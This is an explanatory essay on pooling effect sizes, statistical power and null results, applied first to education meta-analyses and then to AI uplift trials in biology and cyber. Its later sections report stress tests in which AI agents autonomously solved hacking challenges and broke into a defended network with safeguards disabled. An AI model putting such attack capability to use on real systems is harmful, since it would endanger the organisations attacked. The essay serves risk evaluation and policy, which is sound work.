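Comparing two topics' averages would be legitimate if both sets of studies had the same mix of controls, participants and tests. Simpson checked some of the reviews behind the rankings and found that the mix differed. In a review of ability grouping, 82% of the studies used standardised tests, against 48% in a review of homework. In a review of group learning with technology, 13% of studies used low-ability participants, against 26% in a review of advance organisers (outlines that pupils see before a lesson).

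### The defence of broad averages

Higgins co-wrote the Education Endowment Foundation's toolkit, but he does not defend every league table. In 2011 he and Simpson published a critique of Hattie's *Visible Learning*. He and Katsipataki nevertheless argue that teachers have to choose between approaches that nobody has compared directly, and that averages are the best evidence available for doing so. They say the comparisons should be treated "cautiously, but taken seriously", as evidence of what has worked rather than a guarantee of what will. They add that a small effect can be worth having if it is cheap to achieve.

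Higgins, Tanya Vaughan and the Foundation's Jonathan Kay replied to Simpson in *The magic of meta-analysis*, published by Evidence for Learning, the organisation behind the Australian version of the toolkit. They accept that changing the control group, the range of participants or the test changes the effect size, and that this may distort some of the toolkit's estimates. They defend the toolkit on the grounds that it applies the same method to every topic, uses padlocks to rate how secure the evidence is, and gives busy teachers a starting point. A later Evidence for Learning post, *Responding to reservations about meta-analyses*, adds that averaging different outcomes together reflects the variety of things schools try to achieve.

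Simpson replied in *Magic or reality* that readers should check these assurances for themselves. The padlock criteria do not support the defence, because no level requires control groups to be equivalent across studies. The ratings depend on the number and rigour of the meta-analyses, and the highest also depends on whether the studies resemble real schooling and use curriculum or standardised tests. Simpson also disputed that the toolkit treats every topic alike, because its figure for setting and streaming (grouping pupils by ability) came only from low attainers.

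### Why more studies don't remove the bias

Some meta-analysts argue that differences in design "wash out" across enough studies. This is true of random errors. If each study's error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average error shrinks as studies accumulate. Simpson replies that researchers don't choose tests and control groups at random, and that their choices differ systematically between topics.

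Suppose feedback and behaviour programmes both have an effect of 0.3 in an ordinary study, and a more sensitive design doubles it to 0.6. If 80% of feedback studies and 20% of behaviour studies use the sensitive design, the averages will be 0.54 and 0.36. Chance might hide this gap with ten studies on each topic, but with a thousand the gap will still be 0.18, and the confidence intervals will be so narrow that feedback will wrongly look certain to be more effective.

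Moderator analysis is a better answer because it lets researchers compare feedback studies that used standardised tests with behaviour studies that did the same. But they need enough studies of each kind on both topics, and those studies have to report the relevant details. No analysis can show how behaviour programmes compare with doing nothing if, for ethical reasons, nobody has run that experiment. A low I² doesn't help either, because if every study of a topic used the same test and that test inflated effects, the results could agree perfectly and all be too high.

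The defence therefore works for narrow averages but mostly fails for rankings. Combining 20 small trials of volunteer tutoring is a sensible way to learn whether such programmes tend to help, provided the trials are reasonably alike. Ranking the result against an average for homework is a poor way to find out which helps more. A ranking can do harm even when readers treat it as a first step, because it influences which programmes they consider.

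But Simpson's requirement of identical distributions is stricter than some decisions need. Higgins and Katsipataki imagine one topic whose averages all lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and another whose averages lie between −0.1 and 0.2. A narrow test or a restricted sample can multiply an effect several times, but it can't turn zero into 0.7. A difference in control groups could produce that gap, because the measured effect shrinks when the control group receives a strong alternative treatment. A reader who checked that the controls were similar would have some reason to investigate the first topic before the second.

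Few rankings come with that check, and many of the gaps between ranked items are much smaller. One ranking for higher education gives intelligent tutoring software an effect size of 0.35 and testing aids 0.34. The control groups in the software studies ranged from pupils with a human tutor to pupils who were never taught the topic, while the control groups in the testing-aid studies had no testing aids.

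Hattie has defended his conclusions by saying that critics have not shown them to be false. Simpson compares this to a professor who claims that 1,031 is prime because 31 is prime and adding 1,000 changes nothing. The number is prime, but the argument for it is invalid. Similarly, Simpson's criticism shows that we can't judge from the league tables whether feedback is overrated, but it doesn't show that feedback is overrated.

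Relying on effect sizes from other designs may also lead to poorly planned trials. When Simpson wrote, the Education Endowment Foundation had published 32 reports of what it calls effectiveness trials. None found an effect as large as the smallest its trial was designed to detect, and the average effect was less than two-fifths of that size. Simpson blames the use of earlier studies with more sensitive tests and samples to plan the trials. Selective publication of successful early results could also have contributed. A team that used effects from written tests to plan a laboratory trial of uplift would risk the same mistake.

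### Large averages for ChatGPT

Much of this dispute has recurred in research on AI in schools. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, listed ten closely related meta-analyses, each covering 17 to 69 studies, and added their own of 133. They describe the effects of language models on learning as positive but uneven. Agreement among such reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because most draw on the same few years of research and probably include many of the same studies.

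One of the ten, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a "large positive impact" on learning performance, with a g of 0.867. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* objected that many results had been copied incorrectly from the original studies. A second critique, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, concluded that the effect disappears after adjusting for the fact that successful studies are more likely to be published.

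The journal, *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, withdrew the paper on 22 April 2026 in *Retraction Note* (Wang and Fan, 2026). The retraction made news well beyond education research, including in 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The figure of 0.867 can no longer serve as evidence. Before the retraction, Huang and colleagues had adapted their rules for including studies partly from Wang and Fan's. They collected their own data, so this doesn't invalidate their results, but it shows how quickly one review can influence the next.

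Even a meta-analysis without such errors may be hard to interpret. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) use another of the ten as their example, a review of ChatGPT studies by Deng and colleagues. Weidlich and colleagues object that the studies define the treatment loosely, use mismatched or poorly described control groups, and measure outcomes with an unclear connection to lasting learning. They argue that nobody can therefore confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the averages could be too high or too low.

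In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in both reviews and raised a similar concern. If the ChatGPT class also gets new exercises or more feedback, comparing it with ordinary lessons can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the teaching. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding studies whose groups differed in learning method as well as in access to a language model. That rule should help, but it depends on the original papers describing their control groups properly, and Weidlich and colleagues complain partly about papers that don't.

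Most objections to averaging d apply to ratios too, because a ratio also depends on the participants, the control arm and the task.

### Pooling two biology trials

The two largest sets of results on novices and biology discussed so far come from Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Averaging their headline ratios takes a few minutes. Meta-analysts do this on the logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equal and opposite. Each ratio's standard error on that scale is the difference between the logarithms of the two ends of its 95% interval, divided by 3.92 (twice 1.96).

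| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio (95% interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 1.43 | −0.24 |
| Standard error | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-effect weight | 86% | 14% |
| Random-effects weight | 56% | 44% |

The fixed-effect average is 3.3, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.2, which would mean that AI more than triples novices' performance in biology. This average assumes a single true effect, which is hard to believe because Q is 6.4 where chance alone would give about 1, so I² is 84%. The random-effects average is 2.0, with an interval from about 0.4 to 10, so AI could cut success by more than half or multiply it by ten. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats τ² as known when the only evidence for it is one difference between two trials.

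Neither average fits both trials, since 3.3 lies above Hong and colleagues' entire interval and 2.0 lies below Zhang and colleagues' entire interval. A random-effects average is supposed to describe the mean of a wider population of trials, but nobody knows what population these two represent. The average would probably rise if the next published trial were another written test and fall if it were another laboratory trial, even though AI would be no more or less useful than before.

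The weights are also odd. Zhang and colleagues' trial had 57 participants and Hong and colleagues' had 153, yet the smaller trial gets 86% of the fixed-effect weight. Its participants made about 450 attempts, though ten people made most of them, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory result rests on nine successes. Precision is a good reason to prefer one measurement over another of the same thing, but not to count written answers six times as much as laboratory work when judging laboratory work.

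Converting both results to the same scale would not make their average meaningful, because the trials measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio. Hong and colleagues' 0.79 is a risk ratio, but converting it to an odds ratio only changes it to 0.78. Zhang and colleagues measured performance on biology problems at a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether a person completed three laboratory tasks within eight weeks. A chatbot could quadruple the odds of a right answer and have no effect on who finishes the laboratory work, in which case both results would be correct.

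The difference between the trials' results is more useful than their average of 2.0 because it gives researchers something specific to investigate. The first ratio is 5.3 times the second, with an interval from about 1.5 to 19, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The trials also differed in their participants, safeguards and time limits, but researchers can't tell from this calculation which of these mattered.

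### Pooling tasks inside one trial

Few participants completed the three core tasks, so Hong and colleagues did a different kind of averaging. They fitted a statistical model to every participant's success or failure on all five laboratory tasks. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped. The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper limit, but it comes from a different calculation.

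The model uses partial pooling, a compromise between analysing each task separately and assuming that AI had the same effect on all of them. It treats the five effects as draws from a common distribution, much as a random-effects average treats trials. Each task's estimate then moves towards the overall average, and moves further when the task's own data are thin. In a simple version:

task estimate = B × task's own result + (1 − B) × overall average, where B = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

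Suppose τ, the spread of true effects between tasks, is 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and one task's result has a standard error of 0.6. B is then 0.2, so the task's own result gets a fifth of the weight. If that result were a ratio of 0.79 and the overall average were 1.4, the estimate for the task would be about 1.25.

This kind of borrowing explains how the model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the core tasks when the observed ratio was 0.79. That estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the better results in tasks such as cell culture are evidence about the whole sequence. If AI helps with cell culture but misleads people about cloning, the model will shift the cloning estimate in the wrong direction.

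The model also assumes that each participant's general skill affects all five tasks, and that the tasks are otherwise independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Some tasks also opened later than others, and participants chose how to divide their time. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly isolate the effect of AI on an individual task. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and chose this model from four by testing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

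Despite these problems, 1.42 is much easier to defend than the two-trial average of 2.0. All five results come from the same 153 people, divided at random, and anyone who never attempted a task counts as not having completed it. Both arms had the same laboratory, the same eight weeks and the same internet access, so a difference between the cell culture and cloning results can't be explained by the control arm having better tools for one of them. The average is also useful as an estimate of how much AI would help novices with another task like these. Because the model allows for a new task as well as new participants, its interval works like a prediction interval.

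Five results from the same 153 people provide less evidence than five trials with 153 people each. If chance put more of the careful workers in the AI arm, that arm would have an advantage on every task, and averaging the tasks would not remove it. The model allows for individual skill, which widens the interval to reflect this possible imbalance. A second trial with newly assigned participants would protect against it better.

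"Typical" can mean only typical of these five tasks. The estimate is influenced by pipetting, which most people managed, but not by acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, which weren't tested. Anyone applying 1.42 to another part of the process needs a reason to think AI would help about as much there.

### Making future trials comparable

Simpson accepts that relative effect sizes can show which of two treatments worked better if the studies used the same kind of sample, control, test and analysis. He adds that raw effects would then work just as well. Education researchers have rarely met these conditions, partly because thousands of them work independently. Far fewer teams run uplift trials, so coordination is more realistic.

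The most direct way to coordinate is to repeat the same trial in several places. If six laboratories gave similar novices the same task, the same model and the same internet-only control, a random-effects average would have a clear meaning. The prediction interval would estimate the range of uplift to expect in a seventh laboratory. If the laboratories' results differed, the teams would know that the test and the tools were not the cause.

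An easier option is for every team to add one shared task to its own. Suppose 20% of one trial's control arm and 50% of another's complete the shared task. Readers would know that the second trial had stronger participants or better conditions, and that its other results should be interpreted differently. The shared task has to be moderately difficult, or a floor or ceiling effect will hide the difference. Teams must also keep its details private, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found published test questions online, and models may learn the answers in training. The shared task should not replace the others, because a flaw in a test that everyone uses will distort every result in the same direction.

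Shared rules for control arms would be even easier to adopt. Teams could agree on what "internet-only" allows, such as whether participants may use AI summaries in search results, discussion forums or video sites. Hong and colleagues, for example, let control participants read forums but not post in them, and blocked email and messaging.

When trials have to differ in design, good reporting at least lets readers see how they differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, sets out five principles and 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Each guideline comes with a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence. Teams can use the guidelines to design trials, reviewers can use them to assess trials, and standards bodies can build on them.

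The most valuable thing a trial can publish for later averaging is anonymous data for each participant on each task, including the arm, the time spent and the outcome. Another team can then calculate the same measure for every trial, which it can't do from an odds ratio whose underlying model is unclear. Security concerns may prevent full publication in biology or cyber trials, but a trusted institute could hold the data and run the combined analysis. A written test and a laboratory task will still measure different things, but reporting rules can give a meta-analyst enough detail to notice this and keep the two results separate.

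## What a null result rules out, and for how long

A null result is one that is not statistically significant. It can mean that an AI system gives little help, or that the trial was too small to detect the help it gives. Hong and colleagues found that 4 of 77 novices completed the core laboratory tasks with AI and 5 of 76 without it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some readers took this as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. To judge between these interpretations, we need to know which effects the trial ruled out.

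### The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. In a one-sided 5% test, the AI arm's lead is significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck makes half of all results too low. Raising the chance to 80% takes another 0.842 standard errors:

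detectable difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ]

Here p₀ was 0.066 and n was about 76. The success rate with AI, p₁, equals p₀ plus the difference, so we find it by trying values until the two sides of the equation are equal. At p₁ = 0.20, the square root is 0.054, and 2.487 × 0.054 is 0.134, which is the gap between 0.066 and 0.20. AI would therefore have had to triple the success rate, from 6.6% to about 20%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

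Even this is slightly optimistic, because Hong and colleagues didn't end up using this kind of test. They had planned to, but so few people succeeded that they switched to Fisher's exact test, which is stricter. With that test, the success rate would have had to reach about 21 or 22%.

Power describes what a trial could have found, while a confidence interval describes what it did find, so the interval is more useful once the results are in. The trial's 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which just excludes a tripling. In percentage points, the same counts give an interval from about −10 to +7. The two scales support different conclusions:

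| | Success without and with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% and 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% and 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Detectable with 80% power | 6.6% and 20% | 13.4 points | 3.0 |
| Upper end of the trial's 95% interval | | About 7 points | 2.62 |

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable one novice in seven to do this work within eight weeks, which rules out the 15-point gain that forecasters expected. It doesn't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success, which forecasters also expected.

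### Why many large education trials were uninformative

Large trials can also produce unclear results. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials with a total of 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation commissioned 82 of them, and the National Center for Education Evaluation, a US government body, commissioned the other 59. Both publish every result, so selective publication cannot have distorted the findings.

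The trials' average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and their 95% confidence intervals were 0.30 wide on average. An interval of that width around 0.06 runs from −0.09 to 0.21, so it includes slight harm and nearly a year's normal reading progress for an 11-year-old. The trials had an average power of 23% to detect an effect of 0.06, and only nine reached 80%.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged each trial with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the programme works than if it has no effect. They counted a trial as uninformative if the factor lay between 1/3 and 3. By this measure, 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% supported no effect and 23% supported a benefit. (They had first published the uninformative share as 57%, and later corrected it.)

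The same comparison can be made for the laboratory trial. If AI had no effect, each of the nine successes was about equally likely to fall in either arm, and a split of four with AI and five without had a 25% chance. If AI doubled the success rate, each success had a two-thirds chance of falling in the AI arm, and that split had a 10% chance. The data are therefore 2.4 times more likely under no effect than under a doubling, which falls short of the threshold of 3. They are 6.3 times more likely under no effect than under a tripling. The trial is moderate evidence against a tripling but only weak evidence against a doubling.

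Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer three explanations for the weak results in education, and each would mean something different for misuse:

- The earlier research behind the programmes was unreliable. The equivalent for AI is that high scores on biology tests are a poor guide to practical help, which would be reassuring.
- Developers translated sound research into poor programmes, or schools carried them out badly. The equivalent is that novices used a capable model badly, which is much less reassuring because people improve with practice.
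- The programmes worked, but the trials could not detect it. A null result of this kind is no reason to relax.

Nevill, replying for the Foundation in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, points out that detecting an effect of 0.05 would take more than 800 schools. She also objects to calling so many trials uninformative, because most of them compared a programme with usual teaching. A null result may therefore mean that both worked equally well, and schools can still learn from it not to expect large gains.

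An argument like hers applies in biosecurity, where a null result against web search may mean that web search already helps a great deal. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. The risk that novices can do a task can therefore still be high when uplift on it is low.

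Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the analysis of the Foundation's trials to 2025 and found that the intervals had not narrowed appreciably. The typical interval was 0.24 wide, 2.4 times the typical effect on a broad test. They propose running more small experiments that each test one link in a theory. The Foundation had paid for a trial of handwriting practice, on the theory that faster handwriting would free pupils' attention for better writing. The practice didn't make pupils write faster, which a much cheaper study could have established first.

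Uplift researchers could likewise test whether a chatbot helps novices choose suitable materials before paying for eight weeks of laboratory work. But the lesson carries over only partly, because a funder can drop a handwriting programme for good if practice doesn't make pupils faster, whereas a chatbot's bad advice prevents uplift at that step only until a better chatbot arrives.

### Effects that are small but cheap and widespread

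Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that people should judge an effect by the programme's cost and scalability as well as by the effect's size. He proposes, based on 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, calling an effect below 0.05 small, one from 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and anything larger large. He counts a programme as cheap if it costs less than $500 per pupil and expensive if it costs $4,000 or more. The reader then has to judge whether the programme would be easy, reasonable or hard to expand. Free school breakfasts with a medium effect can be a better use of money than intensive tutoring with a large one.

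In misuse, an effect is more worrying when the tool behind it is cheap and easy to spread. Suppose one tool raises an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points but is so expensive that only 50 people use it. Another raises the chance by a tenth of a point and is almost free, so 100,000 would-be fraudsters use it. The expensive tool leads to 5 extra successes and the cheap one to 100. Yet the cheap tool's effect is too small for any affordable trial to detect, though a trial could easily detect the expensive tool's effect.

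Education programmes also tend to weaken as they expand, because their success depends on the staff who run them. Kraft cites 67 programmes that the US government funded because of earlier success, and only 12 of them had significant positive effects at scale. A chatbot depends less on local staff, since every user can have the same model. Its average user may have less training than a trial's volunteers, but a determined attacker can make up for the difference.

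Kraft's size bands should be used only in education. They rank a programme against other programmes, which helps a school with a fixed budget. An effect in the bottom third of uplift trials could still be intolerable if the task were making a weapon. The bands also combine trials of very different designs, even though the median effect was 0.24 in trials with up to 100 pupils and 0.03 in those with more than 2,000. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) found that 36% of effects in education trials were below 0.05, so nobody should assume that a promising approach usually works.

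### When missing a real effect costs more than a false alarm

A trial with a 5% significance test and 80% power has a 5% chance of a false alarm if AI has no effect, and a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size it was designed to find. This suits a school that doesn't want to waste money on a useless programme. For a dangerous task, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm.

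Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would cause a loss L, and that putting safeguards on a harmless one would waste a cost C. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous and the safeguards work, adding them is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21. The developer should then act once the chance of danger reaches about 5%, long before a trial could show that danger is likely.

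The answer also depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous. For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). If only uplift above 2.62 is dangerous, the probability of danger is about 2.5%, and the developer can do without safeguards. If a doubling is dangerous, the probability is roughly 13%, assuming a bell-shaped curve on the logarithmic scale, and the developer should add them. The same trial supports either decision, and statistics can't determine where the threshold should be.

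Researchers can also swap the two error rates, accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm in exchange for a 5% chance of missing a real effect. The swap requires no extra participants, because the two multipliers in the power formula still add to 2.487. With 76 people per arm, the laboratory trial would then have had about a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20%.

The drawback is frequent false alarms. A developer who tested five harmless models this way would have a 67% chance of at least one false alarm, and each could lead to filters that refuse legitimate questions from scientists. A sensible response to such an alarm is a larger trial and temporary protection, rather than a permanent restriction.

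### How to show that uplift is below a limit

Researchers ordinarily start by assuming that AI has no effect, then test whether the data contradict this. If a trial is meant to reassure, they should instead start by assuming that uplift is at least as large as some limit. Drug researchers use this logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than an agreed amount.

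Researchers first set the limit, for example 5 percentage points. Afterwards they calculate a one-sided 95% confidence interval and conclude that uplift is below the limit only if the interval's upper end is. For an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion when it is true, each arm needs:

n = 2.487² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (limit − true uplift)²

With a control success rate of 6.6%, the approximate numbers are:

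| Limit | People per arm if AI adds nothing | People per arm if AI adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 190 |
| 5 points | 305 | 2,300 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | Impossible, because uplift exceeds the limit |

The laboratory trial was about the right size for a limit of 10 points, and its result would have met that limit. But Hong and colleagues designed the trial to find a benefit and did not set such a limit. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the model passes.

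Small trials cannot show that a success rate is very low. Even if nobody in an AI arm of 77 had succeeded, the true success rate could have been as high as 3.8%. To show that it was below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 people in the AI arm and no successes.

Carelessness can also shrink the measured difference in a trial of this kind, for example if control participants secretly use a chatbot or nobody teaches the AI arm to use it well. A developer hoping to show that its model is harmless has less reason to prevent this than researchers hoping to find a benefit. One remedy is to add a third arm that gets help from a human expert. If the expert's help makes no difference either, the test was probably too hard or the trial too short to detect any benefit, so a small difference between the other two arms is not evidence that the model is harmless. It also helps if an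 independent team runs the trial and trains the AI arm thoroughly.

### How quickly the cyber results aged

A well-designed trial still tests only the models its participants used. RAND's trial, which ended in January 2026, found no significant uplift from chatbots on hacking challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands, using models available in April. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

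In the rerun, one model used what another had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. Such runs are not independent, which matters when counting successes, so researchers should restore the target to its original state before each run. But this flaw is unlikely to explain why the agents solved challenges that people with chatbots almost never completed.

Other cyber tests show a similar pace. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the government institute that commissioned RAND's trial, compares seven models on a simulated company network with 32 steps. With the same amount of compute, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Using ten times as much compute improved performance by up to 59%. A null result from a model tested with little compute may therefore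 stop holding once someone gives the same model more.

By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved on to much harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but not with the earlier model's record of no successes.

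These results show that a null result from the chatbots of 2025 is no longer evidence about what AI can contribute to an attack. They don't measure how often an ordinary customer could break into a defended company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The evidence from biology is less dramatic. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 avoided several of the mistakes that had misled participants in the laboratory trial and handled badly written questions better. In molecular cloning, better advice might have added between 0 and 13 successes to the AI arm's 12, which would have put the risk ratio between 0.8 and about 1.8. Only a new trial could show which end of that range is closer to the truth.

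### A model working alone answers a different question

Unlike an uplift trial, a test of a model working alone has no human participants or control arm, so it measures what the model can do. Estimating uplift from its result also requires the success rate of people without AI and an assumption about what people with AI would do.

The simplest assumption is that they would start the model and leave it alone, so a person with AI would succeed about as often as the model does. This is plausible for RAND's challenges, since Sperisen and colleagues consider them open to anyone who can install Claude Code. But in the biology tests of Zhang and colleagues, novices with several models often scored lower than the best model did alone. People can also do better than the model, for example by supplying a password or noticing that it has misunderstood the task.

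The gap is wider in a laboratory. A language model can plan the work, but someone still has to handle the samples, so even a perfect written plan doesn't guarantee a novice any minimum success rate. An agent that completes a cyberattack, by contrast, has already done the part that a novice would find hard.

Where a model does nearly everything, a small trial would be enough to check the assumption. If 8 of 10 novices succeeded with an agent and none of 10 did without it, chance would produce such a lopsided result about once in 2,800 trials. Researchers could run such a trial in a few days, and it would also show whether novices think to use the agent and whether its safeguards stop them.

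### Lessons from running the laboratory trial

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, thinks such trials are valuable but too slow for commercial schedules. AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and preparing its release. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. He proposes running trials about every six months, running quicker automated tests on each new model, and checking the automated tests against the trial results.

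Running trials more often solves only part of the problem. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. If a new trial began every six months with the same publication delay, the newest published result would always concern models 8 to 14 months behind. Publishing within a month of the last session would reduce this to about 3 to 9 months. For policy, publishing quickly is nearly as useful as doubling the number of trials.

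The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology test questions. He considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, because setting up the trial took four people more than a year. At about $12,400 per participant, a trial with the 610 people needed to test a 5-point limit would cost $7.6 million. The true figure would be lower, because most of the costs don't rise with the number of participants.

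He also recommends registering forecasts in advance. The forecasters had expected a large gain, so nobody could say afterwards that the null result had been obvious. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk. The control group's low success rate was just as informative, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do without AI. Knowing that baseline will make a future gain of, say, 15 points easier to interpret.

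Righetti does not think a trial alone should settle the matter. Participants may use models less skilfully than later users will, and his trial covered only novices doing established laboratory work. It is harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts design something new, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

### Whether to act before the results arrive

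One reason to act early is that filters that block dangerous requests can take teams of engineers months to build. If a company waits for a trial to find danger before starting, the model may be in use without protection for most of a year. Righetti therefore wants companies to develop safeguards in advance. Using filters early also lets companies find and fix those that refuse harmless scientific questions. A 5% chance of danger can justify protection, because missing a real danger is worse than adding an unneeded safeguard.

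The case for waiting for stronger evidence is that weaker evidence has often exaggerated treatment effects. Models had outscored experts on biology tests, yet novices who used them in the laboratory gained less than forecasters predicted. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters overestimate effects in social science generally. Restrictions also harm people, including researchers who lose a useful tool. In security, the abilities that help attackers may also help defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that testing only attacks misses this benefit. If a high test score were enough to justify restrictions, a regulator could restrict almost any capable model without showing that it made anyone more dangerous.

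This objection is strong against burdensome, lasting restrictions, such as a ban on scientific uses, but weak against building filters or limiting a few kinds of request while a trial runs, because a developer can undo those measures if the trial finds little uplift. It also assumes that a trial could detect uplift if it existed. A rule that requires proof of harm but accepts any null result would reward developers for running small trials with untrained participants. A fairer rule would require agreement beforehand on the limit, the size of the trial and the date by which the restriction will lapse unless new evidence supports it.

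Before a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that uplift is below a stated limit, and to assess uplift as if the model had no safeguards, because users can remove them. Righetti's proposal of trials every six months assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is true only while it controls access. Once people have copied the weights, a trial that finds dangerous uplift comes too late to change who has the model.
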